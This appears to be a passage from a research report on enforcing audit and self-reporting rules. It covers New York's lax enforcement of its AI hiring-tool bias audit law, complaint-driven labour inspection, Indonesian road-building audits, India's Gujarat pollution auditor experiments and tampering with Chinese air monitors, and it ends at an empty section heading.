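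Six months later, the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. Staff at 311, the city's number for information and complaints, misdirected 75 percent of test calls. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that they told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The city's records did not identify most of the test calls as complaints about hiring software. The low number of complaints the commissioner had mentioned was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

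Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The firm sells these audits, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, though that could also expose faults in its own work.

The department had found one potential violation at 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office. According to DLA Piper's account, it had not used the workbook or consulted the office.

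A more basic problem was that the department chose these 32 companies from lists of companies with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review could therefore find faulty reports, but not employers that had no report. As a result, the Comptroller's comparison doesn't show how likely the department was to catch the most serious violation, which is using a covered tool without any audit.

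Multiplying the two results shows roughly how weak the system was. If a complaint has a 25 percent chance of reaching the department, and the department recognizes one violation in 17, then a complaint has about a 1.5 percent chance of leading to a finding (0.25 × 1/17).

This is only an illustration. The 17 violations were only potential, and the 12 test calls are compatible with anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent of calls getting through. The calculation treats the two failures as independent, although better staff might have fixed both. It also covers a single complaint by phone, but people could complain online too, and many applicants might complain about the same employer.

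### Did the department lack the power to investigate?

Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allowed proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. *Null Compliance* instead attributes part of the problem to the law, which it describes as relying on complaints and giving the department no power to investigate proactively. If that were right, the city would need a new law to fix enforcement.

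The Comptroller's reading is better because the department has general powers that cover the laws it enforces. Its commissioner can issue subpoenas and open an investigation without waiting for a complaint. The review of 32 companies was a small proactive effort. The researchers were right, however, that the text of Local Law 144 itself contains no investigative powers.

The department could have used subpoenas to answer the question that the Cornell students couldn't. It could have picked 50 large employers at random and asked each one which hiring software it used, how much weight it gave the results, and why it considered itself exempt. Some of the answers would have been unclear because the definition is unclear, but the department would have had a first estimate of how many employers the law covered and how many of those had no audit. Null compliance therefore resulted partly from the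 department's choices, as well as from the law's design.

The department told the Comptroller that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, which is reasonable for an agency that received a new and technical job without new money. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this point is much weaker because it had hardly looked for any. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor the yearly audit requirement and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might review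 some of them.

### Could something other than weak detection explain the results?

Perhaps very few tools were in scope, which would explain both the small number of audits and the 23 employers that said the law did not apply to them. This can't be the whole explanation, because several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. No one can say how much of the gap it explains without the kind of inquiry that the department declined to make. Such an inquiry might show that most employers had exempted themselves lawfully, in which case the city would need a broader definition of covered tools more than it would need inspectors.

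Some employers probably withheld audits because they feared lawsuits, since their lawyers may advise them that breaking a city rule is less risky than publishing a bad result. One employer had removed a report showing impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the Cornell study began, though nobody outside the company knows why. *Null Compliance* also found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in its sample were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers were hiding bad results.

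The larger sample makes this pattern less suspicious. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because the 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had an independent 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one. Many employers therefore published an unfavorable number despite any fear of litigation.

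Employers' fear of federal action may also be changing. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a campaign by the Trump administration against disparate-impact protections, which cover practices that disadvantage a group even without intent to discriminate. Burrows formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces these protections in employment. If federal investigators are less likely to use a low ratio against an employer, publishing one becomes less risky, although private plaintiffs can still sue. A rise in published audits since 2025, without better enforcement by the city, would suggest that fear of federal action had kept employers from publishing.

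The effect of small fines is harder to assess because the department so rarely imposed any. An employer with a potentially damaging audit might have ignored the law even if it expected the city to find out, as the break-even calculation for New York showed. The size of the fine is also uncertain, because the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, and no court had to decide.

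None of these explanations accounts for the faults in the reports that employers did post, since these employers had an auditor and had accepted the risk of publishing. The Comptroller's staff found far more potential violations in these reports than the department had. A lack of legal access can't explain that difference, because the reports were public. More likely, the department's staff lacked the expertise to recognize a bad audit or did not use the help available to them.

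This is good evidence that the department's detection was poor, but weaker evidence that poor detection caused employers to break the law. Checking whether more employers comply after detection improves would be a better test.

### What changed in 2026

Such an improvement may now be under way. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor has since given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

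So far, the department has used its new capacity most visibly outside Local Law 144. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, and that it will support the city's enforcement of wage and hour laws. The division can clearly analyse a company's data, but it is less certain whether it will ask employers for their hiring data. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's audit, rather than a case against an employer, as the notable development under Local Law 144.

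New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the department starts inspecting employers at random while the fines and the definition of a covered tool stay the same, comparing the number and quality of published audits before and after would roughly test whether weak detection had made the audit law less effective.

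## Can complaints stand in for inspections?

New York's department waited for complaints about hiring software and received few, partly because the city's information line misrouted callers. American labour law is an easier place to study whether few complaints mean few violations, because its agencies have long depended on complaints. In 2008, complaints prompted 76 percent of the investigations opened by the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces the federal minimum wage and overtime rules (Weil 2010, *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*).

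### Do complaints come from the places with the most violations?

David Weil and Amanda Pyles's 2005 article, *Why Complain?*, tested whether complaints track violations. It compared complaints per worker in each industry with violations per worker, estimated from a government household survey. The survey includes workers who haven't complained, so it can reveal violations that the agency never hears about.

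*A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement* (Galvin, Round and Fine, 2020) recounts that the industries with the most complaints were mostly not the ones with the most violations. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers wage and safety law, reports that actual conditions explain only a small part of how often workers complain. Weil cites a conservative estimate of about 130 overtime violations for every complaint, though the ratio varies widely between industries.

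Galvin and colleagues repeated the exercise for San Francisco's minimum wage, using complaints to the city's labour office from 2005 to 2018.

| Industry | Estimated violations per 10,000 workers | Complaints per 10,000 workers | Violations per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private households | 5,098 | 4 | 1,327 |
| Food services and drinking places | 2,392 | 80 | 30 |
| Social assistance | 1,524 | 2 | 811 |
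| Food manufacturing | 1,471 | 5 | 293 |
| Repair and maintenance | 526 | 27 | 19 |

An office that chose inspections based on complaints would visit repair shops far more often than social assistance providers, even though the providers had nearly three times as many violations per worker. It would almost never investigate private households, where about half of workers seem to have earned less than the minimum wage.

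Complaints were still better than no information. Fifteen industries appeared among the ten highest or ten lowest on both measures. The two measures agreed in ten of them. Three others had many violations and few complaints, and two had the reverse. The last column overstates how many victims go without help, because one complaint can lead to payments for a whole workforce. In the 2018–19 fiscal year, the office resolved 278 cases under all its laws and recovered money for 6,845 workers, or about 25 per case. At that rate, a complaint might cover a large share of the victims in restaurants, which had 30 violations per complaint, but it would make little difference in private households. The count also leaves out complaints that some workers made to state or federal agencies instead.

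*Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) reports a newer survey in which 38 percent of retail and food service workers said they had experienced violations. Of those workers, 26.5 percent complained, mostly to management, and 1.4 percent reported the problem to a state or federal agency. At those rates, 10,000 such workers would include 3,800 who had experienced violations, but only about 53 who had reported them to an agency.

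### Why the worst-treated workers complain least

A complaint helps everyone at a workplace, but the person who makes it bears the risk. Suppose an employer underpays 50 workers by $500 each, a complaint has a 50 percent chance of recovering the money, and retaliation costs whoever complains $1,000 on average. The complaint is worth $12,500 to the workers as a group (50 × 0.5 × $500) but only $250 to the person who makes it, so nobody complains.

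In *Compliance and the Complaint Gap*, Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 980 workers at 98 of California's largest service firms and observed that workers in the worst conditions are often the most afraid of retaliation for using their rights. Immigration status and ignorance of the law also make workers less likely to complain.

Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, studied how fear affects workers' complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, in agriculture, construction and manufacturing. On average, places with more serious injuries in one year had more complaints the next. But as the Hispanic share of the workforce rose, injuries rose and complaints fell.

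Between 2008 and 2013, counties joined a federal programme called Secure Communities at different times. Local agencies had to share the fingerprints of people they arrested with immigration authorities, which raised the risk of deportation. Grittner and Johnson compared changes across counties, industries and years. They estimated that the programme cut complaints by at least 18 percent and raised injuries by at least 16 percent in workplaces where all the workers were Hispanic, relative to workplaces where none were. Neither effect appeared where a union represented the workers.

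This is unusually good evidence that weak detection causes violations, because the programme made workers less willing to complain without changing the safety rules or fines. Grittner and Johnson found that the replacement of experienced workers with new ones, one of the other ways immigration enforcement could have raised injuries, did not explain the result. They also found more safety violations at the affected workplaces. The evidence also supports using complaints to enforce safety rules, since employers would not have cut back on safety if the threat of a complaint had never restrained them.

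### Government audits and village meetings in Indonesia

Labour studies rarely compare complaints with inspections in the same setting. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compared them in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Villages normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that an audit was certain. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

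Olken separately tested villagers' participation. Project officials already had to account for their spending at public meetings, but villagers considered it rude to attend uninvited, and the village head usually issued the invitations. In some villages, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations for each meeting. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, which villagers put in a sealed box. A team member then summarised the comments at the meeting.

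To measure theft, engineers dug ten samples from each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The team surveyed suppliers for prices and asked workers about their wages. It also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally goes missing without any theft. Olken then calculated

missing spending = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated actual cost)

which is roughly the percentage missing. If a village reported $8,000 and the engineers estimated $6,400, the result would be 0.22, or about 22 percent.

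| Change in missing spending, in percentage points | Whole road | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain government audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

Audits cut missing spending on the road from 27.7 to 19.2 percent. In the table, only this effect and the effect of invitations on labour were statistically distinguishable from zero, both at the 10 percent level. The effect of audits was clearer (9.1 points) when Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so the effect came from the threat of an audit.

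Participation did little overall to reduce missing spending, even though invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent. Villagers protected their wages but not the materials, which made up 68 percent of road spending. A worker who exposed stolen wages might get them back, while a villager who exposed missing gravel would share the benefit with the whole village. In Olken's survey, villagers seemed to know more about missing materials than about missing wages, which suggests that a lack of information does not explain the difference. Officials could also influence who took part. The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools distributed them, which kept village leaders from steering the forms to supporters.

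Olken's comparison may understate the effect of participation because it averages villages that expected an audit with villages that didn't. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages expecting one. If the reanalysis is right, villagers can partly replace auditors, but they may stop watching when they expect an audit.

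In Olken's study of village road projects, about 19 percent of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were faulty procedures or missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, so some officials may have switched to a benefit that the auditors did not check. Punishment also mattered, since Olken estimated that audits cut missing spending to about 6 percent where the village head faced an election within two years. An inspection that is certain to happen can therefore have a low detection probability, p, if it doesn't produce proof, and it deters less when the penalty is weak.

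### Inspections that nobody asked for

Random inspections show whether inspecting helps at workplaces where nobody has complained. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but did not. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

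A larger federal programme gave a similar result. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each randomly assigned OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, or 9 percent. That implies a typical workplace in the programme would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that time. The programme concentrated on workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Inspecting an ordinary office would therefore probably prevent far fewer injuries.

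Johnson, Levine and Toffel also used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. Inspecting those workplaces could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as the actual inspections did. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, and injuries are easier to predict than the effect of an inspection. But both methods need records of where harm occurs, and New York has no comparable list of employers whose hiring software is likely to be biased.

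These studies compare inspections with no inspections, rather than with complaints. Weil offers a more direct comparison. In fast food and hotels, investigations that the Wage and Hour Division started on its own generally deterred other businesses more than investigations prompted by complaints did. The reason is uncertain, but the division may have publicised its own investigations more. If so, it could get some of the same benefit by publicising complaint cases.

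### What complaints do better

Grittner and Johnson note that OSHA inspected less than 1 percent of the eight million workplaces it regulated in 2016. At that rate, if OSHA chose workplaces purely at random, it would inspect the average one less than once a century. Workers are there every day, and the agency spends little on the information they provide until it investigates.

Complaints are also fairly accurate when they arrive, though a lack of them is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* reports that inspectors found serious violations at half the worksites OSHA visited after complaints. In 2008, 20 percent of the Wage and Hour Division's complaint investigations found no violation, down from 41 percent in 1998. The division credited the drop to better screening of complaints.

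Insiders can also reveal things that an inspector would struggle to find, such as a second set of accounts or an order to mislead an auditor. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts in exposing fraud, and exposure did not depend mainly on investors, auditors or the securities regulator. People were more likely to come forward when they had access to information or stood to gain a financial reward. A study of exposed frauds can't show how many others stayed secret because no insider spoke up, but it suggests that a regulator without informants would miss a lot. Recent AI laws with whistleblower clauses rely on similar insiders.

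### When complaints work

Complaints work best when the victim can see the harm, knows that it breaks a rule, can reach the enforcer and is safe from retaliation. Evidence from the Indonesian villages suggests that the victim also needs a personal stake in the outcome. A cook who isn't paid overtime can see the loss, will often know that it is illegal and may recover the money. A job applicant is unlikely to notice that a bias audit is missing and would gain little from reporting it.

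New Yorkers evidently do complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection about violations they can see. The department received 2,494 worker complaints in 2025, including 525 about protected time off, according to its *Worker Protection Metrics*.

Governments can improve some of these conditions. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially when American states barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. Because the laws protected both activities, whistleblowing may account for only part of the effect. Workers also have to believe that a legal protection will be enforced. Federal law has long forbidden retaliation against workers who complain to OSHA, but Grittner and Johnson describe its enforcement as practically non-existent.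 Unions may help more. In the survey by Weil and colleagues, unionised workers were eight times as likely to complain to the government, although workers who join unions may already be more willing to complain.

A regulator must also act on the complaint. The US Labor Department declined to pursue about 20 percent of wage complaints from 2014 to 2019 and did not systematically record why, according to GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act*. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the department was screening out weak complaints or ignoring good ones.

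Weil proposed that the Wage and Hour Division use complaints and inspections together. The agency would investigate a complaint more fully if it came from an industry with many violations but few complaints, since other victims there are probably staying silent. It would also link that complaint to inspections of similar businesses. Complaints from industries with few violations would get less attention. The agency can sort industries this way because a household survey lets it estimate violations without relying on complaints. No such survey exists for missing or false audits, so a regulator would need random inspections to do the same sorting.

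## Do auditors paid by polluters tell the truth?

Between 2009 and 2011, four economists worked with the pollution board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test back-checks, which are rechecks of auditors' work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often reported false readings when factories chose and paid them. The same auditors were much more truthful when someone else chose them, paid them and rechecked their work. In a parallel experiment, the team doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen factories, and pollution barely fell.

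### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1995, farmers sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering yearly audits of the plants most likely to pollute.

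The auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the board. The rules look strict. Audit teams need technical degrees and must renew their certificates every two years, and an audit firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board can decertify an auditor that files false reports. It can also close a plant that files no report and cut off its water and electricity.

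The plants hired and paid the auditors. Plants and auditors both told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that disclosed their payments reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped measurements and made up the results.

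The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits, partly because the board did nothing with them. The court refused in 2010 and, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), told the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives".

Plants had a reason to want false reports, because an honest report of very high pollution could lead to an expensive penalty. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about 10 percent of the plants in the study.

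### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which plants the colleges would visit.

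In the first year, the researchers set no penalty for inaccurate reports. In the second, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of control plants. The auditors there did not know that back-checks were possible, and the board never received the results. The researchers could therefore measure how truthful auditors were under the old system.

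Pollution varies from day to day, so a back-check can differ from an honest reading taken ten days earlier. But this variation should cause differences in both directions, so it wouldn't make auditors' readings consistently lower.

### What the back-checks found

The clearest evidence of invented readings came from measurements of soot and dust from boilers. Auditors in the control group reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit and that 73 percent of all plants were at 75 to 100 percent of it. The back-checks found that 59 percent of plants were over the limit and only 19 percent were in that range.

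The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-checks did not. Clustering alone wouldn't prove fraud, because plants might spend only what they need to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants could already meet. But in either case the back-checks would have clustered there too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to make a clean client look dirtier, so some auditors were probably writing down a plausible number without measuring anything.

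The pattern held across all eight pollutants in the analysis. The table combines the researchers' estimates for the second year.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Excess in auditors' reports, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but it did not end them. For soot and dust, auditors under the new system still reported 39 percent of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

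The reform made reports more accurate but did not get more plants to submit them. In each of the two years, about 30 percent of plants under the new system filed no report, a share not distinguishable from the control group's. Some of these plants said the rule did not cover them, as many employers in New York did. The missing reports may have come from some of the worst polluters, since Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the control group avoided filing.

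### Did better auditors replace worse ones?

The new system might have produced more accurate reports only because it attracted auditors who were already honest. Suppose an honest firm reports 60 percent of readings as compliant wherever it works, and a lenient firm reports 90 percent. If the honest firm did most of the audits under the new system, reported compliance would be lower there even though neither firm had changed its behaviour.

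The researchers could test this because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Their method, auditor fixed effects, compares each firm's reports under the new system with its own reports under the old one. In the example, both firms would show a difference of zero. The real firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, a slightly larger drop than the 15 points in the simple comparison, so a change of auditors can't explain the result.

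The comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors became more honest because they were earning more overall or because they knew researchers were studying them. In either case, their reports should have improved at all their plants.

However, the 18-point figure comes from audit reports alone. The researchers also made the same within-firm comparison using the gap between audits and back-checks. That estimate also suggested more truthful reporting, but it was based on far fewer readings and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

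### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. J-PAL, a research centre with which the economists are affiliated, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

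Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The board's penalties may explain why. When it responded to a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10 percent of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time. A plant at 12 times the limit could therefore substantially lower its risk of these penalties by halving its pollution, even though it would still be breaking the law, while a plant at 1.3 times the limit had much less to gain from cutting its pollution.

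This result is less certain than the finding about auditors. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The researchers thought those extreme readings were genuine because the plants that produced them had records of heavy pollution. The comparison covers at most 236 plants because the researchers excluded all those due to receive extra inspections in the parallel experiment.

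It is also unclear exactly why the plants cleaned up. The researchers presumed that managers expected the board to see more honest readings. But auditors also recommend ways to control pollution, and those who actually visit a plant can give better advice. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, but they may also have benefited most from this advice.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. The cost estimate includes new pollution-control equipment but not the cost of running it.

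### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment introduced random assignment, the fixed fee, back-checks and accuracy pay together, because it had too few plants to test each separately. In the earlier condition for an honest auditor, bD > K, these changes raised the chance of a back-check (b) and probably what an auditor loses if exposed (D), and lowered what an auditor gains by pleasing the client (K). The experiment therefore can't show whether auditors had lied mainly because nobody checked them or because the plants paid them.

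The higher fee alone probably would not have worked. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system, but travelling to the plant and measuring properly cost an extra 26,000. An auditor who expected no checks could have kept the higher fee and continued to invent readings.

Some evidence suggests that paying auditors bonuses for accuracy helped. Auditors under the new system reported falling pollution during the first year, as one would expect if plants were cleaning up. The pollution they reported then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump in the control group. The researchers did not randomise who received bonuses, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

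The evidence on back-checks is weaker but more relevant to the detection hypothesis. After the colleges visited one of an auditor's control plants, that auditor's reports on control plants became more accurate. These plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the chance of another back-check seems to have improved accuracy on its own. But the researchers called this evidence tentative, and they did not choose which control plants to visit entirely at random.

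Back-checks might also be less effective in the long run if plants kept choosing their auditors. A plant could keep hiring whichever firm was most willing to risk being caught filing a false report, so a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business.

### Why more inspections barely reduced pollution

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested a more obvious remedy, inspecting plants more often. The experiment covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit study. In the year before it began, the average plant was inspected about 1.2 times, and around 40 percent of plants were inspected less often than the rules required. The researchers roughly doubled the inspection rate for 480 randomly chosen plants.

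Compliance rose only slightly, mainly because plants that would have been just over the legal limit moved just under it. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) estimates the effect on average pollution as a reduction of 0.016 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, among plants that received no other intervention by letter.

The extra random inspections were poorly targeted. Before the experiment, officials already focused on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The random inspections found many more plants polluting at one or two times the limit. But they found no additional plants at five or ten times the limit, according to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the same researchers.

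This mattered because the board saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Suppose an inspection of an ordinary plant has a 1 percent chance of leading to closure. Going from one inspection a year to two would raise the yearly chance of closure only to about 2 percent. The plant's manager would have little reason to spend more on running its pollution controls, even though inspectors were finding more violations.

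The officials who decided whether to act did not know which inspections were extra ones added by the experiment, and the researchers found no sign that they treated those results differently. But officials often took no action, whichever plant was inspected. The supplement's figures imply that they took none about 70 percent of the time even when a plant's latest reading was more than five times the limit.

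Most plants had installed the pollution controls that the board required, and the controls worked well when plants ran them. But an inspector who takes a half-hour reading a few times a year can't tell whether a plant runs them on other days.

Duflo and colleagues used the results to simulate letting officials choose where to send the extra inspectors. They estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment did not test this directly, so the estimate depends on their model of how plants and officials behave.

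Random inspections reduced injuries at American workplaces, but the large federal programme focused on dangerous sites, where inspectors were more likely to find serious problems. In Gujarat, the pollution board was already visiting many of the worst plants.

### Checking auditors or inspecting more

The inspection experiment is the cleaner test of whether weak detection makes rules fail, because it increased the number of visits without changing the pollution limits or penalties, whereas the audit experiment also changed who chose and paid the auditors. The inspection experiment's weak result counts against the idea that companies will comply if a regulator just looks more often. Companies also need to expect consequences from what the regulator finds.

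The two results seem to conflict, because it is not obvious why honest audits would make the dirtiest plants clean up if the board already knew which plants those were. Officials may have suspected the right plants but lacked good measurements. The researchers found that the board's information on pollution was poor despite its targeting. Honest audits could have given officials documented readings from three visits a year, which would make a severe penalty easier to justify. Neither experiment tested this explanation. The plants also differed, with textile factories making up about 90 percent of those that filed audits but 45 percent of those in the inspection study.

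A single back-check can influence an auditor's work at many plants, while an extra inspection covers only one. Suppose an auditor falsifies reports for ten clients, and each report has an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check that would expose the lie. The chance that at least one exposes the auditor is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If that risk keeps the auditor honest, the regulator gets better information on all ten plants. This works only if the regulator acts on what the back-checks reveal.

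A later experiment in Surat suggests that the response to a pollution reading can matter a lot. Every factory had devices that sent continuous readings to the board, but only half joined a market in which they had to trade permits for their emissions. J-PAL reports that the factories in the market polluted 20 to 30 percent less than the others. Since both groups had the same devices, better measurement alone can't explain the difference. The market gave factories a reason to cut every unit of pollution, while the old rules mostly punished extreme cases.

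### What happened to the reform

Gujarat adopted much of the new audit system but left out the on-site back-checks. The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but the High Court did not give permission until 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state.

The new guidelines also provided for rechecks of auditors' work. According to 3ie, as of 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending engineering colleges to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the feasible suggestions and kept the rest for later. None of the officials explained why rechecks had to wait, but 3ie suggested that the cause might be a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

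This omission makes the reform much weaker evidence for the value of checking auditors. An auditor can no longer win a client by being lenient, but it can still save money by inventing readings, and a plant can still offer it a bribe. The researchers had warned that without back-checks, side payments could easily undermine higher fees. The 80 percent drop in false reports therefore may not apply to the statewide system.

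The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the experiment in its guidance on independent verification, and India's national clean air programme encouraged other states to copy Gujarat's system. The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on similar schemes but did not adopt them. Neither state had a third-party audit system or a court order requiring one. As of 2019, the rules they followed required plants only to certify their own compliance once a year.

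## What do self-reported measurements miss?

Under many pollution and tax rules, the company, taxpayer or local government reports its own figures, and the regulator uses them to judge compliance without an auditor. Researchers have checked such figures against sources the reporting party did not control, such as a satellite, an inspector or an employer's payroll. The self-reported figures usually understated the problem. The gaps ranged from under 2 percent to more than a third, and some arose without any false figures.

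### China's air readings before and after automation

Chinese cities used to run their own air monitors, and from 2005 the central government judged city leaders partly on environmental targets. It later required automatic monitors, which cities adopted on different dates. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and after each switch. Reported concentrations of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the old system had been recording about 74 percent of the true level (1/1.35).

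A real increase in pollution probably doesn't explain the gap, because the air would have had to get worse in each city on the day its monitors changed, and satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump. It is harder to say how much of the gap was deliberate. Old instruments and careless sampling could also produce low readings, and new equipment would remove those errors at the same time as any falsification.

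Automation did not end the tampering. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe officials spraying water near sensors to lower the readings and, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed almost all of its roughly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose the firms, paid them and spread each one's work across several provinces so that none would grow close to local officials.

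City governments could still give these firms other business. Before the reform, the chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm that would run its monitors was 12.5 percent, and the reform raised it by 16.6 percentage points. This effect appeared only in cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution while satellite readings stayed the same, and officials took fewer enforcement actions against polluters near the stations. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that this collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the cities that signed these contracts.

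This complicates the lesson of the Gujarat audit experiment, in which auditors became more honest after plants stopped choosing and paying them. China had also stopped cities from choosing and paying their monitors, but cities could still reward lenient monitors in another way. China also had no routine back-checks to expose such leniency, although satellite data could have provided a rough check.

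### Accurate readings on convenient days

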